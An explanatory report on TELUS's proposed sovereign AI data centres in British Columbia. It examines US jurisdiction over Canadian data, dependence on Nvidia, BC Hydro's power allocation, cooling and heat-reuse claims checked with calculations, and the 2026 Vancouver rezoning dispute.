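| | US hyperscaler in Canada | Canadian firm renting from a US operator | TELUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location of data** | Canada | Canada | Canada |
| **Owner of the computers** | US company | US company | TELUS |
| **Operator** | US company or its subsidiary | US company | TELUS teams in Canada |
| **Reach of US courts** | Clear | Clear for the operator; encryption can limit what it hands over | Disputed |
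| **Main chips and software** | American | American | American |

### How likely an order is

Fekete and Salloum wrote in October 2025 that there were no documented cases of foreign authorities obtaining Canadian businesses' data from cloud services. ITIF makes a similar point, citing transparency reports from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that disclose no handover of Canadian business customers' content to US law enforcement. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Fekete and Salloum acknowledge, such reports do not usually separate out requests for data stored in Canada, so a Canadian case might go unnoticed. Still, the worldwide figures for business content stored outside the United States are very low.

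A US warrant must concern a suspected crime, and a company's trade secrets are rarely evidence of one, so most businesses training a model in Kamloops would have little to fear from US prosecutors. A defence department, or a company under US investigation, would have more reason to worry. US intelligence agencies also have powers under other laws, so the safeguards on criminal warrants do not cover every way American authorities might get data.

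Canada uses similar powers. An Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to disclose data it kept in France, relying on the company's presence in Canada. The Canadian government could not consistently object to every order of this kind, because its own police seek them too.

### Dependence on Nvidia

After TELUS opened the Rimouski site, a journalist asked Solomon how Canada could claim sovereignty when US agencies could legally access servers and software from any American company. Solomon spoke about balancing sovereignty with trade and mentioned "two-key systems", but iPhone in Canada found no clear answer in his reply. The question treated US access to data and dependence on American suppliers as the same risk. Selling TELUS a chip does not give Nvidia control of TELUS's data, so the CLOUD Act does not normally let a court obtain that data from Nvidia. The main risk from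 an American supplier is that it might stop supplying.

Besides the hardware, Nvidia was to license its Nvidia AI Enterprise software to TELUS. Much AI software also relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. If a site switched to another maker's chips, the operator and its customers would have to adapt and retest their CUDA-based software. *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (Shannon, 2026) argues that this makes the "sovereign" label misleading. Switching would not necessarily end the dependence on the United States, since Nvidia's main competitor, AMD, is also American.

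TELUS promises "no vendor backdoors" on its product page. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, so keeping backdoors out protects data. But a supplier can still pressure a customer by withholding products and support.

Chips already in Kamloops would probably keep working the day after a cut-off, but over the following months the operator might miss security fixes, run short of spare parts, and have trouble renewing software licences. After a few years, the site's chips would be much slower than those of competitors elsewhere. The British Columbia plan was especially exposed to a halt in new sales, because TELUS meant to keep adding GPUs until 2032.

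The US government has the legal power to impose a cut-off. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export a product, depending on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. The rules also cover software and technical information, so they can restrict updates. They apply to many chips that factories outside the United States make with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The rules still apply after a chip is sold, so a Canadian owner may need US permission to resell it to a buyer in another country.

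US controls on AI chips are aimed mainly at China, and so far a Canadian company buying Nvidia GPUs for Canadian customers has not ordinarily needed an individual licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system that limited how many chips most countries could buy, but exempted Canada and 17 other close partners from those limits. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap the system, two days before the main requirements were due to apply. Canadian operators still have to check who their customers are, because renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies could trigger US licensing requirements.

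This treatment depends on American policy, which the US government can change without Canada's consent. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic cut off access to some of its models after a US national security order. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, called the "off switch" an investment risk for provinces counting on data centres. The order concerned models, which a company can disable remotely, whereas it cannot easily disable chips in someone else's building. But a data centre whose customers mostly want to run American models could lose much of its business if access to those models were cut off.

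### What Canadian ownership is worth

Supporters of sovereign compute can accept much of this and still argue that ownership matters. Canada's government can regulate a Canadian owner and, in an emergency, ask it to put hospitals or public services first. An American parent company might have conflicting orders from its own government. A foreign company can also turn off a rented service today, while Canadian-owned machines would run for years without new supplies, giving Canada time to look for other suppliers or negotiate. Ottawa's bargaining position would still be far from equal, but somewhat better than it is as a customer of US cloud services.

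The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, supports the new definition of a sovereign provider and wants Ottawa to use similar criteria in federal contracts to keep public money from ending up with foreign firms, McIntyre reports. Appleton is concerned about security. More than 80 per cent of Canadian cloud services rely on foreign infrastructure, and the Department of National Defence uses a version of Microsoft 365. Appleton wants defence systems moved to Canadian-controlled infrastructure outside US jurisdiction, with the encryption keys also under Canadian control. This is an argument for some sovereign compute, but not necessarily for TELUS, which might not be outside US jurisdiction.

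ITIF thinks the ownership debate is mostly a distraction. It wants the government to specify who holds the encryption keys, who can log in and whether auditors can check, and then buy from any company that meets those conditions. It notes that actors linked to China compromised at least 20 federal networks over four years and that average ransom payments reached $1.13 million. Domestic ownership would not have stopped those attacks, and hyperscalers can spend far more on security than a Canadian rival. These are good reasons to put cybersecurity first, but past hacks are little help in judging whether a future US government would use its technology companies as leverage, which is the danger that most worries supporters of sovereign compute.

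ITIF also compares cloud computing to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, which Canada relies on without owning an equivalent. But the comparison supports ITIF's opponents at least as much, because the European Union spent billions of euros on its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on one under US military control.

ITIF's economic argument is stronger. Cloud services get cheaper and better as they grow, so a provider confined to Canada would struggle to match the hyperscalers on price or features. ITIF believes Canada's bigger problems are that it adopts technology slowly and struggles to turn research into products and grow its companies. Funding data centres does little to solve these problems. Geist, too, suspects that companies want public funding for investments they would have made anyway, although he sees some benefit in more competition from Canadian providers.

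British Columbia has already tried one form of data sovereignty. After the United States passed the PATRIOT Act in 2001, the province placed strict limits on where public bodies could store personal information and who could access it from abroad. It removed the most restrictive limits in 2021 so that public bodies could "use modern tools". Universities and hospitals had found it hard to do without foreign software. Domestic AI capacity would give them somewhat more choice, but only if the software they wanted ran on it.

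Geist would start with a "blocking statute" that imposes serious penalties on any company that hands over data in breach of Canadian rules. A provider could show a US judge that obeying a disclosure order would expose it to those penalties in Canada, and the judge might narrow or cancel the order. The statute would cost far less than a data centre and could also protect data on American-owned machines, but it is not certain to work. In the Bank of Nova Scotia cases of the 1980s, US courts enforced their demands and imposed heavy fines even though foreign secrecy laws forbade disclosure.

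Laws and purchasing rules that favour domestic providers can also provoke the US government. Geist (2026) describes a US strategy of using the CLOUD Act to claim access to data anywhere while using trade policy against countries that try to move data out of reach. According to ITIF, US officials have already objected to Ottawa's plans for a sovereign cloud, and the group fears retaliation against Canadian firms that sell to American governments.

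ITIF would reserve the tightest controls for defence, intelligence and classified work. Even if health research were included, these users would probably need only a small part of the capacity TELUS planned. Most ordinary businesses have less reason to pay extra for a Canadian owner.

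## Electricity, cooling and heat reuse at the B.C. sites

When it announced the project, TELUS had secured 85 MW of the roughly 150 MW it planned to use in British Columbia. The rest depended on a competition for electricity that the province had opened three months earlier. The company's environmental figures, including its claim that waste heat would warm 150,000 homes, were mostly based on it getting the full amount.

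### How a data centre gets connected

A company that wants a large supply of electricity applies to BC Hydro and joins its interconnection queue. The utility's engineers check whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load, then work out what new equipment the site needs and how much it would cost. The largest sites usually connect to the high-voltage transmission network, and smaller ones to the distribution network that also serves homes and shops.

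Until 2026, BC Hydro took requests from data centres in order, as it did for any other customer, and had a legal duty to serve everyone who met its conditions. The province changed this with Bill 31, which became law on 27 November 2025, and a regulation that took effect on 1 February 2026. Energy minister Adrian Dix said that taking requests in order without planning for them was "just chaos", according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026). BC Hydro's chief executive, Charlotte Mitha, warned that this approach could make power less affordable and reliable for existing customers.

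The province also wanted to keep power for industries it considers more useful. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* argues that AI and data centres bring limited benefits compared with electrifying mines or gas production, which do not have to compete for power. Phan Nay reports that BC Hydro expects the province to need up to 9,700 gigawatt-hours more electricity a year by 2035. Running constantly, the full TELUS cluster would have accounted for about 14 per cent of that increase.

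The new limits are 300 MW for AI data centres and 100 MW for conventional ones over two years, according to BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026). AI projects can also use whatever the conventional ones leave over. For the year from February 2028, the limits fall to 150 MW and 50 MW. The yearly rate stays the same because the period is half as long, although BLG describes the change as a further tightening.

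Dix called the 400 MW a significant allocation, equal to about 35 per cent of the output of the province's new Site C dam. BLG considers it modest. Alberta gave 1,200 MW to two projects, one of which received 970 MW.

### The competition for power

Anyone who wants 10 MW or more for a new data centre has to compete, as does anyone adding that much to an existing one or converting another kind of site. BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* sets out the timetable for the 2026 round:

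1. Applicants submit their bids by 9 March, with a financial guarantee of $25,000 per megawatt.
2. BC Hydro rejects those that fail its minimum requirements, which include adequate finances and a willingness to cut electricity use on 24 hours' notice.
3. The remaining applicants pay for a study of how BC Hydro could connect them. They receive the results in August.
4. They can then improve their bids before the final evaluation.
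5. BC Hydro notifies the winners in mid-September.

Bidders must offer to pay at least 10 per cent more than the standard rate. They score more points if they offer a higher price or agree to cut their electricity use more when the grid is short. BC Hydro also considers economic benefits, benefits to First Nations, the environment and data sovereignty.

A winning bid does not guarantee electricity. BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) explains that it only allows a company to proceed to the rest of the connection process. BC Hydro accepts or rejects each request in full, so a company that asks for 50 MW cannot receive 30 MW. The utility said it might publish overall results but would keep individual bids private. No list of winners appears to be public.

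### Where the 85 MW came from

TELUS obtained its 85 MW outside this competition. The Government of British Columbia (2026) exempted projects already well advanced. Transmission customers qualified by signing an agreement for a facilities study (the detailed design of their connection), and distribution customers qualified by paying a design deposit. BC Hydro spokesperson Susie Rieder told Phan Nay that the TELUS sites already had agreements and would pay standard rates.

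The 85 MW therefore came on top of the 400 MW on offer and without the price premium, which would have added at least $7 million a year at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

BC Hydro would not reveal how much power each site had, but the split can be estimated from other published figures. In February, Westbank's partner Allied said that BC Hydro had committed 39 MW to 150 West Georgia, according to Daily Hive's *10-storey, artificial intelligence-focused data centre pivot*. TELUS planned to use 26 MW at M3, the Mount Pleasant site, and now expects to reach 20 MW in Kamloops. The three figures total exactly 85 MW. The match could be a coincidence, but if it is not, it would explain why TELUS is now aiming for 20 MW in Kamloops rather than the 25 MW maximum it gave in May.

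The other 65 MW or so was never assured. On these figures, almost all of it was for 150 West Georgia, which needed another 61 MW to reach full size. Allied described a "clear path" to 50 MW there but only "potential" for 100 MW. Even the 11 MW increase from 39 to 50 MW would probably have had to enter the competition, because it exceeds 10 MW.

TELUS or one of the developers may have applied for the extra power by the March deadline, two months before the announcement, but BC Hydro does not disclose applicants. The guarantee for 61 MW would have been about $1.5 million, very little for a project costing billions. If nobody applied, BC Hydro expects to hold the next round in early 2028, when 61 MW would be about two-fifths of the AI limit. The downtown building was due to open in 2029, so it could easily have started with less than half its planned power.

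### Who holds the Vancouver power now

Neither BC Hydro nor the companies have said publicly what happened to the Vancouver power when TELUS left. Based on the figures above, that power was 65 MW of the original 85 MW.

The downtown share of the power probably stayed with the site, because Allied reported the 39 MW as a commitment to the development three months before TELUS announced that it would be the tenant. The power was to arrive through a new underground line from a substation in Chinatown. Creative Energy, which had originally wanted the line for electric steam boilers, owned the land when the city rezoned it in 2023, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Not up to code*. The holder of the power for M3 is harder to infer because nobody published a figure for that site before TELUS joined.

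If the electricity agreements belong to the property owners, Westbank can offer its new partner two sites with power already arranged. If TELUS signed them, the partner may need TELUS to transfer them, assuming BC Hydro allows that. Without a transfer, the partner would have to compete for power in 2028, which could delay Westbank by years.

### How liquid cooling works

A rack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips produces about 120 kilowatts of heat, as much as 80 portable heaters, in a space the size of a wardrobe. Fans would have to move about 10 cubic metres of air per second to remove that heat if the air warmed by 10 °C. Water warming by the same amount would need to flow at only about three litres per second.

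TELUS planned to use "direct-to-chip" cooling, according to iNFOnews. In a typical system of this kind, the heat moves through several stages:

1. **Chip to coolant.** A metal block full of tiny channels, called a cold plate, sits directly on each processor. Pumps push coolant through the channels, where it absorbs the chip's heat.
2. **Coolant to building water.** Pipes carry the warm coolant to a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates with coolant on one side and the building's water on the other. Heat passes through the metal, but the liquids never mix. The coolant then returns to the chips.
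3. **Building water to the heating network.** A second heat exchanger, or a heat pump if the network needs hotter water, passes the heat on to other buildings.
4. **Surplus heat to the outdoors.** If the network cannot use all the heat, the building has to release the rest through cooling equipment, usually on the roof.

Some parts of a server, such as power supplies and network equipment, often have no cold plates. Fans cool them instead, and their heat is harder to reuse because it ends up in the room's air.

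"Closed-loop" means the coolant circulates instead of evaporating. A building with a closed loop can still release the heat outdoors through either dry coolers, which blow outdoor air over pipes, or cooling towers, which evaporate water. Dry coolers need almost no water but usually use more electricity, particularly in hot weather.

### What TELUS compared itself with

TELUS promised 80 per cent less cooling energy and 90 per cent less water than "traditional data centres". In its release, TELUS did not identify those data centres or give their age or climate. Chris Madan of TELUS qualified both figures with "up to", which makes them maximums.

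As with the efficiency claim for Rimouski, the 80 per cent applies to only part of the electricity a site uses. The IEA estimates that cooling takes between 7 and 30 per cent of the total. Suppose a traditional site uses 100 units of electricity, including 30 for cooling. TELUS would need six units for cooling and 76 in total, a saving of 24 per cent. If the traditional site were already efficient and used seven units for cooling, the saving would be less than 6 per cent. Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus* reported that the sites would be 80 per cent more energy-efficient overall, which can't be right because most of the electricity goes to the computers.

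The saving may also depend on the season. Madan linked it to the transfer of heat from the downtown site into the steam plant below. In July, when the plant's customers need little heat, the data centre would have to run more of its own cooling equipment. If a heat pump did some of the cooling, TELUS could also make the data centre look more efficient by counting the pump's electricity as part of the heating system's consumption.

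TELUS told Phan Nay that the sites would save about 300 million litres of water a year at full scale. If that is a 90 per cent saving, the baseline is about 333 million litres a year, and the sites would still use about 33 million, or about 90,000 litres a day.

TELUS's baseline of 333 million litres is surprisingly low. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. The two Vancouver sites, at a combined 126 MW, would produce about 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours of heat a year. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 1.6 billion litres, roughly five times the baseline. TELUS may have assumed that a traditional site in Vancouver's mild climate needs evaporation for only part of the year. It may also have used a smaller load, since M3 alone would need almost exactly 333 million litres. Either way, the 90 per cent figure does not seem to come from comparing the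 sites with an unusually wasteful one.

Dry coolers can achieve such a reduction in water use, but they could make the 80 per cent energy target harder to meet on hot days. TELUS also planned to use recycled water from BC Place, which would reduce demand for drinking water but not the total amount of water used.

Rachel Kitchin of the environmental group Stand.earth raised a different concern in the iNFOnews article, that some cooling systems contain PFAS, synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly in the environment. Direct-to-chip systems often use treated water or a mixture of water and glycol, which can be free of PFAS. But some refrigerants in chillers and heat pumps count as PFAS under broad definitions, and TELUS did not say in its release what its equipment would contain.

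### M3 and the Neighbourhood Energy Utility

Heating buildings with data centres is a sound idea. In views published by the International District Energy Association (2026), engineer Matthew Klippenstein argues that a well-designed data centre near a heating network can reduce gas use and emissions in Vancouver. The association promotes such networks, and his argument addresses the general potential rather than TELUS's figures. No independent engineering assessment of the two sites appears to be public.

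The city's Neighbourhood Energy Utility would be a fairly easy match for M3 because it distributes hot water. Liquid leaves a data centre at around 60 °C, according to Bartlet's University of Calgary student poster, *Waste Heat Recovery and Utilization Potential from Data Centres in Alberta*. That is warm enough for many heating systems without further heating. Older buildings and very cold days may require hotter water, which a heat pump could provide.

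The utility already uses heat pumps to extract heat from sewage. According to the City of Vancouver, its new heat pumps are over 300 per cent efficient, meaning they deliver more than three units of heat for each unit of electricity. This is possible because most of the heat comes from the sewage. Water from a data centre is much warmer than sewage, so a heat pump would need less electricity to heat it to the required temperature.

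But M3 would produce far more heat than the utility can use today:

| | Heat per year |
|---|---|
| M3, running constantly at 26 MW | about 228,000 MWh |
| Everything the utility supplied in 2025 | 63,000 MWh |
| The part that came from sewage | 41,000 MWh |
| The part that came from other sources, mainly gas | 22,000 MWh |

M3 could therefore have supplied the whole network more than three times over. Its heat would reduce emissions only by replacing gas rather than sewage heat, and the gas share equalled only about a tenth of M3's output. City staff told Phan Nay that the data centre could help the utility expand. The utility would have to expand a great deal to use most of the heat.

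Seasonal demand makes reusing the heat harder. The utility's average output was about 7 MW, but it has 28 MW of gas boilers for winter peaks, in addition to its 9.8 MW sewage plant. M3 would give off nearly the same amount of heat every hour of the year. The network might be able to use all of it on the coldest days, but in summer it would need only a little for hot water.

### Why warm coolant cannot make steam

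Milind Kandlikar, the professor who warned of stranded assets, thought the downtown site had an advantage over Mount Pleasant because it sits directly above an existing heating plant. The short distance would help, but temperature is a much bigger problem because Creative Energy mainly distributes steam, which is hotter than a data centre's waste heat.

Water boils at 100 °C at normal pressure. Steam under enough pressure to travel through a city is hotter, reaching 150 °C at about five times normal pressure. Heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, so no amount of coolant at 60 °C can boil water at either pressure.

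Recovered heat could preheat the water that enters Creative Energy's boilers. Warming a kilogram of water from 10 °C to 55 °C takes about 190 kilojoules, while turning it from water at 10 °C into steam at 150 °C takes about 2,700. Preheating would therefore provide at most about 7 per cent of the energy, and less if the water already comes back warm from customers.

A heat pump could raise the temperature further, but its efficiency falls as the gap grows. The theoretical maximum is

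heat delivered ÷ electricity used = *T*<sub>hot</sub> ÷ (*T*<sub>hot</sub> − *T*<sub>source</sub>),

with temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Real machines reach roughly half of this. Starting from water at 55 °C, which allows for a small loss in the heat exchangers, the results for 100 MW of waste heat are very different:

| | Hot water at 85 °C | Steam at 150 °C |
|---|---|---|
| **Theoretical maximum** | 358 ÷ 30 = 12 | 423 ÷ 95 = 4.5 |
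| **Realistic ratio** | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| **Extra electricity needed** | about 20 MW | about 80 MW |

Making steam from the heat of a 100 MW data centre could therefore take almost as much electricity as the data centre itself uses. It would still be more efficient than making the same amount of steam in electric boilers. But Gillespie's description of the project as "using every electron twice" leaves out the extra power the second use needs.

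Creative Energy could avoid the problem by supplying hot water to some buildings instead. That would suit new buildings near the plant, whose owners can choose their equipment from the start. Converting the existing system would be a major undertaking because it has 14 kilometres of steam pipes and more than 200 customer buildings, including a hospital.

The details were unsettled when TELUS left. Westbank had not filed a city application for the new building by late July, according to Daily Hive, and Creative Energy was not due to start installing equipment in its new plant until late 2026. Hemmadi wrote in May that "some of the heat" would go to the downtown system, a more cautious claim than the one in TELUS's release.

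### Checking the 150,000 homes

Entwistle said that the Vancouver data centres "will heat more than 150,000 homes". Elsewhere in the release, TELUS wrote that they would heat the "equivalent" of 150,000. It did not publish a calculation, but a simple one gives the same number. Assume that the sites use 130 MW, slightly more than the published 126 MW, and that they run at full power all year:

130 MW × 8,760 hours = 1.14 million MWh

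1.14 million MWh ÷ 150,000 homes = 7,600 kilowatt-hours per home

This is a plausible amount for a modern apartment. A 75-square-metre home would use this much at about 100 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year for heating and hot water.

Measured heat use in Vancouver suggests a higher number. The Neighbourhood Energy Utility produced 63,000 MWh for buildings with a little over 10,000 residents, or about 12,600 kilowatt-hours per home if two people live in each. The true figure is lower because the utility also heats a university, a community centre and several businesses, and some heat escapes from the pipes. The average home on the network probably uses between 7,600 and 12,600 kilowatt-hours. Phan Nay's article has a much less generous comparison, in which the electricity for the entire 150 MW cluster could heat 85,000 homes, or about 15,500 kilowatt-hours each.

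A larger problem is that the calculation counts all the heat as useful. Suppose that a third of the homes' yearly demand is for hot water, spread evenly over the year, and that the rest is for heating during the six colder months. With 150,000 homes connected, demand would average about 217 MW in the colder months and 43 MW in the warmer months, while the data centres would supply a steady 130 MW. The homes would use all of this heat in the colder months and need other boilers as well, but two-thirds of it would go to waste in the warmer months. Over the year, the homes would use about two-thirds of the heat supplied.

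The table applies this estimate, then subtracts an assumed 10 per cent for pipe losses. The last row also reduces the power to the 65 MW that the Vancouver sites seem to have secured.

| Heat counted | MWh per year | Homes at 7,600 kWh | Homes at 12,600 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heat from 130 MW | 1,140,000 | 150,000 | 90,000 |
| After summer surplus | 760,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| After pipe losses too | 680,000 | 90,000 | 54,000 |
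| The same, with 65 MW | 340,000 | 45,000 | 27,000 |

Even these estimates are generous in some respects, because they assume that the chips always run at full power, that the cooling system captures all their heat, and that someone builds the heat pumps needed to raise it to the right temperature. The electricity used by the heat pumps would add some heat, but that heat would come from additional power rather than from the chips' waste heat.

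Heating 150,000 homes would also require enough connected buildings to use the heat. TELUS said the two networks would support over 50 million square feet of real estate. Divided among 150,000 homes, that is about 333 square feet each, the size of a small studio apartment. Hospitals and other large buildings can use more heat per square foot than homes, but probably not enough to absorb all the heat from the data centres. The 150,000 figure is therefore best understood as the maximum heat the sites could give off, expressed as the number of homes it could heat.

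All of these plans were for Vancouver. TELUS did not tell Phan Nay anything about the heat from Kamloops, the one site it is still developing, and has not announced a plan to reuse it.

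## Opposition and planning decisions in Vancouver, May to December 2026

TELUS and Westbank needed Vancouver's city council to rezone M3, an office building in Mount Pleasant, before they could open a data centre there. In July 2026 the council scheduled a public hearing on the rezoning, cancelled it two days beforehand and postponed the decision until after the October election. The council that took office in November wants an independent impact assessment before the city rezones land for any data centre. In early December, another round of public consultation on M3 was still to come.

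### Why the city had a say

M3 is in an industrial zone, I-1A, which did not allow "bulk data storage", the city's term for a data centre. Westbank applied to move the site into a CD-1 zone, whose rules are written for a single development. The new rules would allow data storage and a ground-floor café, according to the City of Vancouver's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026). The city staff's hearing summary, *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), describes the building as three storeys with two levels below ground, though news reports had disagreed about its height.

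The city received the plans on 4 September 2025, four months before ISED called for proposals and eight months before the TELUS announcement. TELUS could therefore have told ISED that M3's zoning was under way.

The downtown site was at a much earlier stage. As of late July, Westbank had not filed an application for the data centre at 150 West Georgia, Daily Hive reported. It may not have needed another rezoning, since the city had rezoned the land in 2023. In a July motion, Councillor Lucy Maloney referred to the "rezoning" of M3 but only to "permitting approval" downtown. City officials, rather than councillors, usually decide on development permits, so the council may have had less say over the downtown site, the larger of the two.

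A rezoning in Vancouver goes through several steps:

1. **Application.** The developer submits its plans, and the city posts them online for comment. This does not mean that staff support them, as the city told a resident on Shape Your City's *1926-1978 E Broadway rezoning application*, a page about another site.
2. **Staff report.** Planners review the proposal and send the council a recommendation, with a draft by-law and conditions.
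3. **Referral.** The council votes on whether to send the application to a public hearing. A "yes" at this point is not an approval.
4. **Public hearing.** Residents write in or speak, and the council then approves the rezoning in principle or refuses it.
5. **Enactment.** Once the developer has met the conditions, the council votes on the by-law itself. Until it passes, the developer has no new rights to the site and spends money at its own risk.
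6. **Permits.** The developer still needs permits to build.

The Tyee (2026) reported that M3 did not legally require a hearing because the proposal fitted the city's official development plan, but staff recommended one anyway. Provincial law prohibits hearings for mostly residential projects that fit the plan, according to the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), a staff report on another rezoning.

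### The protests

Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old Vancouver resident, had been following disputes over data centres in the United States when he learned of the plans for his own city. He organised the first protest with a friend, Mary Easton, and hundreds of people attended. The group that grew out of it, No AI Vancouver, planned a third rally for 26 July. By late August it had between 300 and 400 people, according to LaRocque in *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver* (Fishman, 2026).

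Two parties on the city council took up the issue. The Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE), a left-wing party represented by Councillor Sean Orr, called for a moratorium. In May, according to COPE's *ORR Report*, Orr had asked whether residents would choose data centres as the best use of the city's infrastructure, energy and space. The party joined marches, held town halls and started a petition that had nearly reached its goal of 10,000 signatures by late August. COPE put the petition on a campaign website called Evict Ken Sim, so the petition was also a way to find supporters for the campaign against the mayor.

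Maloney's party, OneCity, wanted the city to regulate data centres before it approved more. Daily Hive's *Vancouver councillor wants to pump the brakes on AI data centres* described Maloney's plan as a pause until the city had a way to assess the data centres' effects.

### The objections and the answers to them

Emily Lowan, the B.C. Green leader, said that AI data centres would raise families' energy bills and strain the grid. Solomon Yi-Kieran, a COPE candidate for council, pointed to places in the United States where this had happened. The province has responded by limiting the power for new data centres and charging them more for it, so American bills are a weak guide to British Columbia's. But TELUS's 85 MW was exempt, which makes these measures less reassuring about this project than about future ones.

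**Water.** Metro Vancouver, the regional authority, banned all lawn watering from 1 May, ten days before the TELUS announcement. Lowan complained that people were taking shorter showers while the government expected them to welcome data centres. One resident told the council, in a letter of opposition published with the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), that even a closed-loop system would use as much water as "multiple golf courses".

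TELUS responded with its promise of a 90 per cent saving in water, MobileSyrup reported. Its figures work out to 90,000 litres a day, roughly what a few hundred people use at home. By comparison, Fishman writes that a Microsoft data centre in Ontario has approval to use up to 39.75 litres per second, or about 3.4 million litres a day. If TELUS is right, its water use would be a minor problem for a city of Vancouver's size. But residents had no evidence beyond the company's own claims, which was a good reason to ask for an independent assessment.

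Cooling equipment runs day and night, and Maloney doubted that the city's noise by-law dealt properly with a constant or low-frequency hum. Staff proposed adding the M3 site to that by-law as part of the rezoning. This was a routine step, also recommended for a tower of homes and hotel rooms on Hornby Street, and it did not address whether the by-law's limits suited data centres. In letters published by the City of Vancouver (2026), a supporter of the rezoning wrote that modern data centres are "silent to the outside world". That is doubtful for a building that has to release up to 26 MW of heat. If M3 used dry coolers to save water, it would need large outdoor fans, which could make noise harder to control.

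Some opponents wanted homes on the sites instead. Westbank replied that the project would displace no housing. This was true of both properties but did not address what else Westbank could build there. The objection was stronger downtown, where an earlier design had included homes and a hotel. M3 is on industrial land, so Maloney's complaint that data centres could take up scarce space for other businesses was more relevant there. A software engineer who supported the rezoning called data centres "real industrial infrastructure" and the conversion a sensible use of protected industrial land.

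Maloney cited a Virginia state audit to argue that data centres create fewer permanent jobs than other uses of the same land. TELUS answered with its promise of permanent jobs, reported as 525 across the three sites.

A rough calculation for M3 supports Maloney. Daily Hive's figure of 77,000 square feet includes the two underground levels. If all five levels are about the same size, the three above ground have about 46,000 square feet, enough for 230 office workers at 200 square feet each. M3 was to use about a sixth of the project's power, and a sixth of the 525 jobs would be about 90. Offices would therefore employ more than twice as many people if Westbank could find tenants, but in a weak market some of the space might have stayed empty.

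Yi-Kieran said that communities would bear the project's costs while "tech bros and CEOs rake in the profits" (Jäger, 2026, *COPE calls for moratorium on AI data centres*). TELUS pointed to its $9 billion estimate of the project's economic value. Maloney proposed a larger community amenity contribution, the cash or facilities that the city negotiates from developers when it rezones their land. This could have worked for M3, but it would have been less useful for the downtown site if that site needed only a permit rather than rezoning.

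**Distrust of AI.** Jäger found that many people at one of the protests objected to AI itself and argued that its harms outweighed its benefits. TELUS could not win them over with better cooling or more jobs. Kris Krüg, who heads the BC AI Ecosystem Association, told the council in November that people's concerns were legitimate, but that they would need computing power from somewhere and that today it mostly comes from elsewhere "on someone else's terms". He wanted the city to ask whether the harm from a data centre was acceptable and whether the public would share in the returns. Someone who thinks AI does more harm than good would probably find the harm unacceptable however well the building was designed.

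### The July votes

The M3 application reached the council on 14 July. Maloney tried to move it to the next day's committee meeting, where councillors were also due to debate the motion on data centres. Sim and six councillors voted that down. The council then agreed to hold a public hearing on 23 July, with Orr and the Green councillor Pete Fry opposed and Maloney abstaining. Planning staff recommended that the council approve the rezoning with conditions.

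The next day, Maloney (2026), in *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure*, asked the council to have staff report on several things:

- how to make applicants pay for an independent assessment of a data centre's effects before any rezoning or permit
- how to check whether data centres fit the city's climate targets
- noise and other effects at existing sites, including a conversion already under way at 175 West Cordova Street
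- whether the noise by-law needed changes
- how to enforce developers' promises, for example through a special business licence with yearly disclosure of water use, power use and noise
- how to secure more public benefit

CTV News' *Council debates AI data centres within Vancouver* (2026) mentioned New York's moratorium alongside the proposal. Maloney was asking for less than that, but under the motion, staff would also have had to report on the assessment, enforcement and public benefit before the council scheduled a decision on M3. Passing it would therefore have meant cancelling the hearing set for eight days later.

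All 21 people who came to speak supported the motion, according to the City of Vancouver's *Report to Council* (2026). The same seven council members as the day before voted it down. Only Orr and Councillor Rebecca Bligh joined Maloney in supporting it, and Fry was absent. The minutes record no reasons for the votes against. At the same meeting, the council backed a plan by Mike Klassen of ABC Vancouver, Sim's party, for a technology hub. Maloney told Dellplain that wanting a regulatory framework was "not anti-business or anti-tech", and that a city should neither cheer for every new technology nor oppose it on principle.

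On 21 July the council reversed its decision to hold the hearing. Lisa Dominato of ABC had first wanted only to reschedule it, but the council voted unanimously, with Sim absent, to reopen the matter and then to send the application back to staff for more public consultation. The motion cited the "unusually high level of public interest" and the amount of other business on the schedule.

Activists treated the reversal as a victory. Yi-Kieran said it "shows that turning out works". Orr was more cautious and told Fishman that it "really came down to fortunate timing". Applications had piled up because the council had not met during the FIFA World Cup, and those with many speakers could have taken up the little time left before August.

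Both reasons probably mattered. The minutes support Orr's account, since on 14 July the council was already adding and cancelling meetings to cope with an "extraordinarily high number of agenda items". But public opposition added to the scheduling problem, because hearings take longer when more people sign up to speak. The letters against M3 from the week before the reversal filled 33 pages. The ABC councillors had rejected Maloney's safeguards only six days before the vote, so the vote does not show that they had changed their minds about data centres. The council could well have approved the rezoning if the hearing had gone ahead.

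### Polls and the October election

LaRocque said the delay had turned data centres into an election issue, and No AI Vancouver set out to ask every candidate for their position on AI. In September, COPE campaigned for a moratorium and for rules on AI use at city hall and in schools.

Opponents of the project did well in the city election. Fry, who had voted against sending M3 to a hearing, was elected mayor. Yi-Kieran won a council seat, and Orr and Maloney kept theirs. Klassen was the only ABC councillor to win re-election, according to Daily Hive's *Vancouver City Council's first 11 motions signal a strong change in direction* (2026).

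It is much harder to tell whether data centres had anything to do with this. ABC's opponents also differed from it on housing, transport and many other issues, so someone who voted against ABC over rents would also have helped elect opponents of the data centres. Separating these motives would take a survey of why people voted as they did, and none appears to be public.

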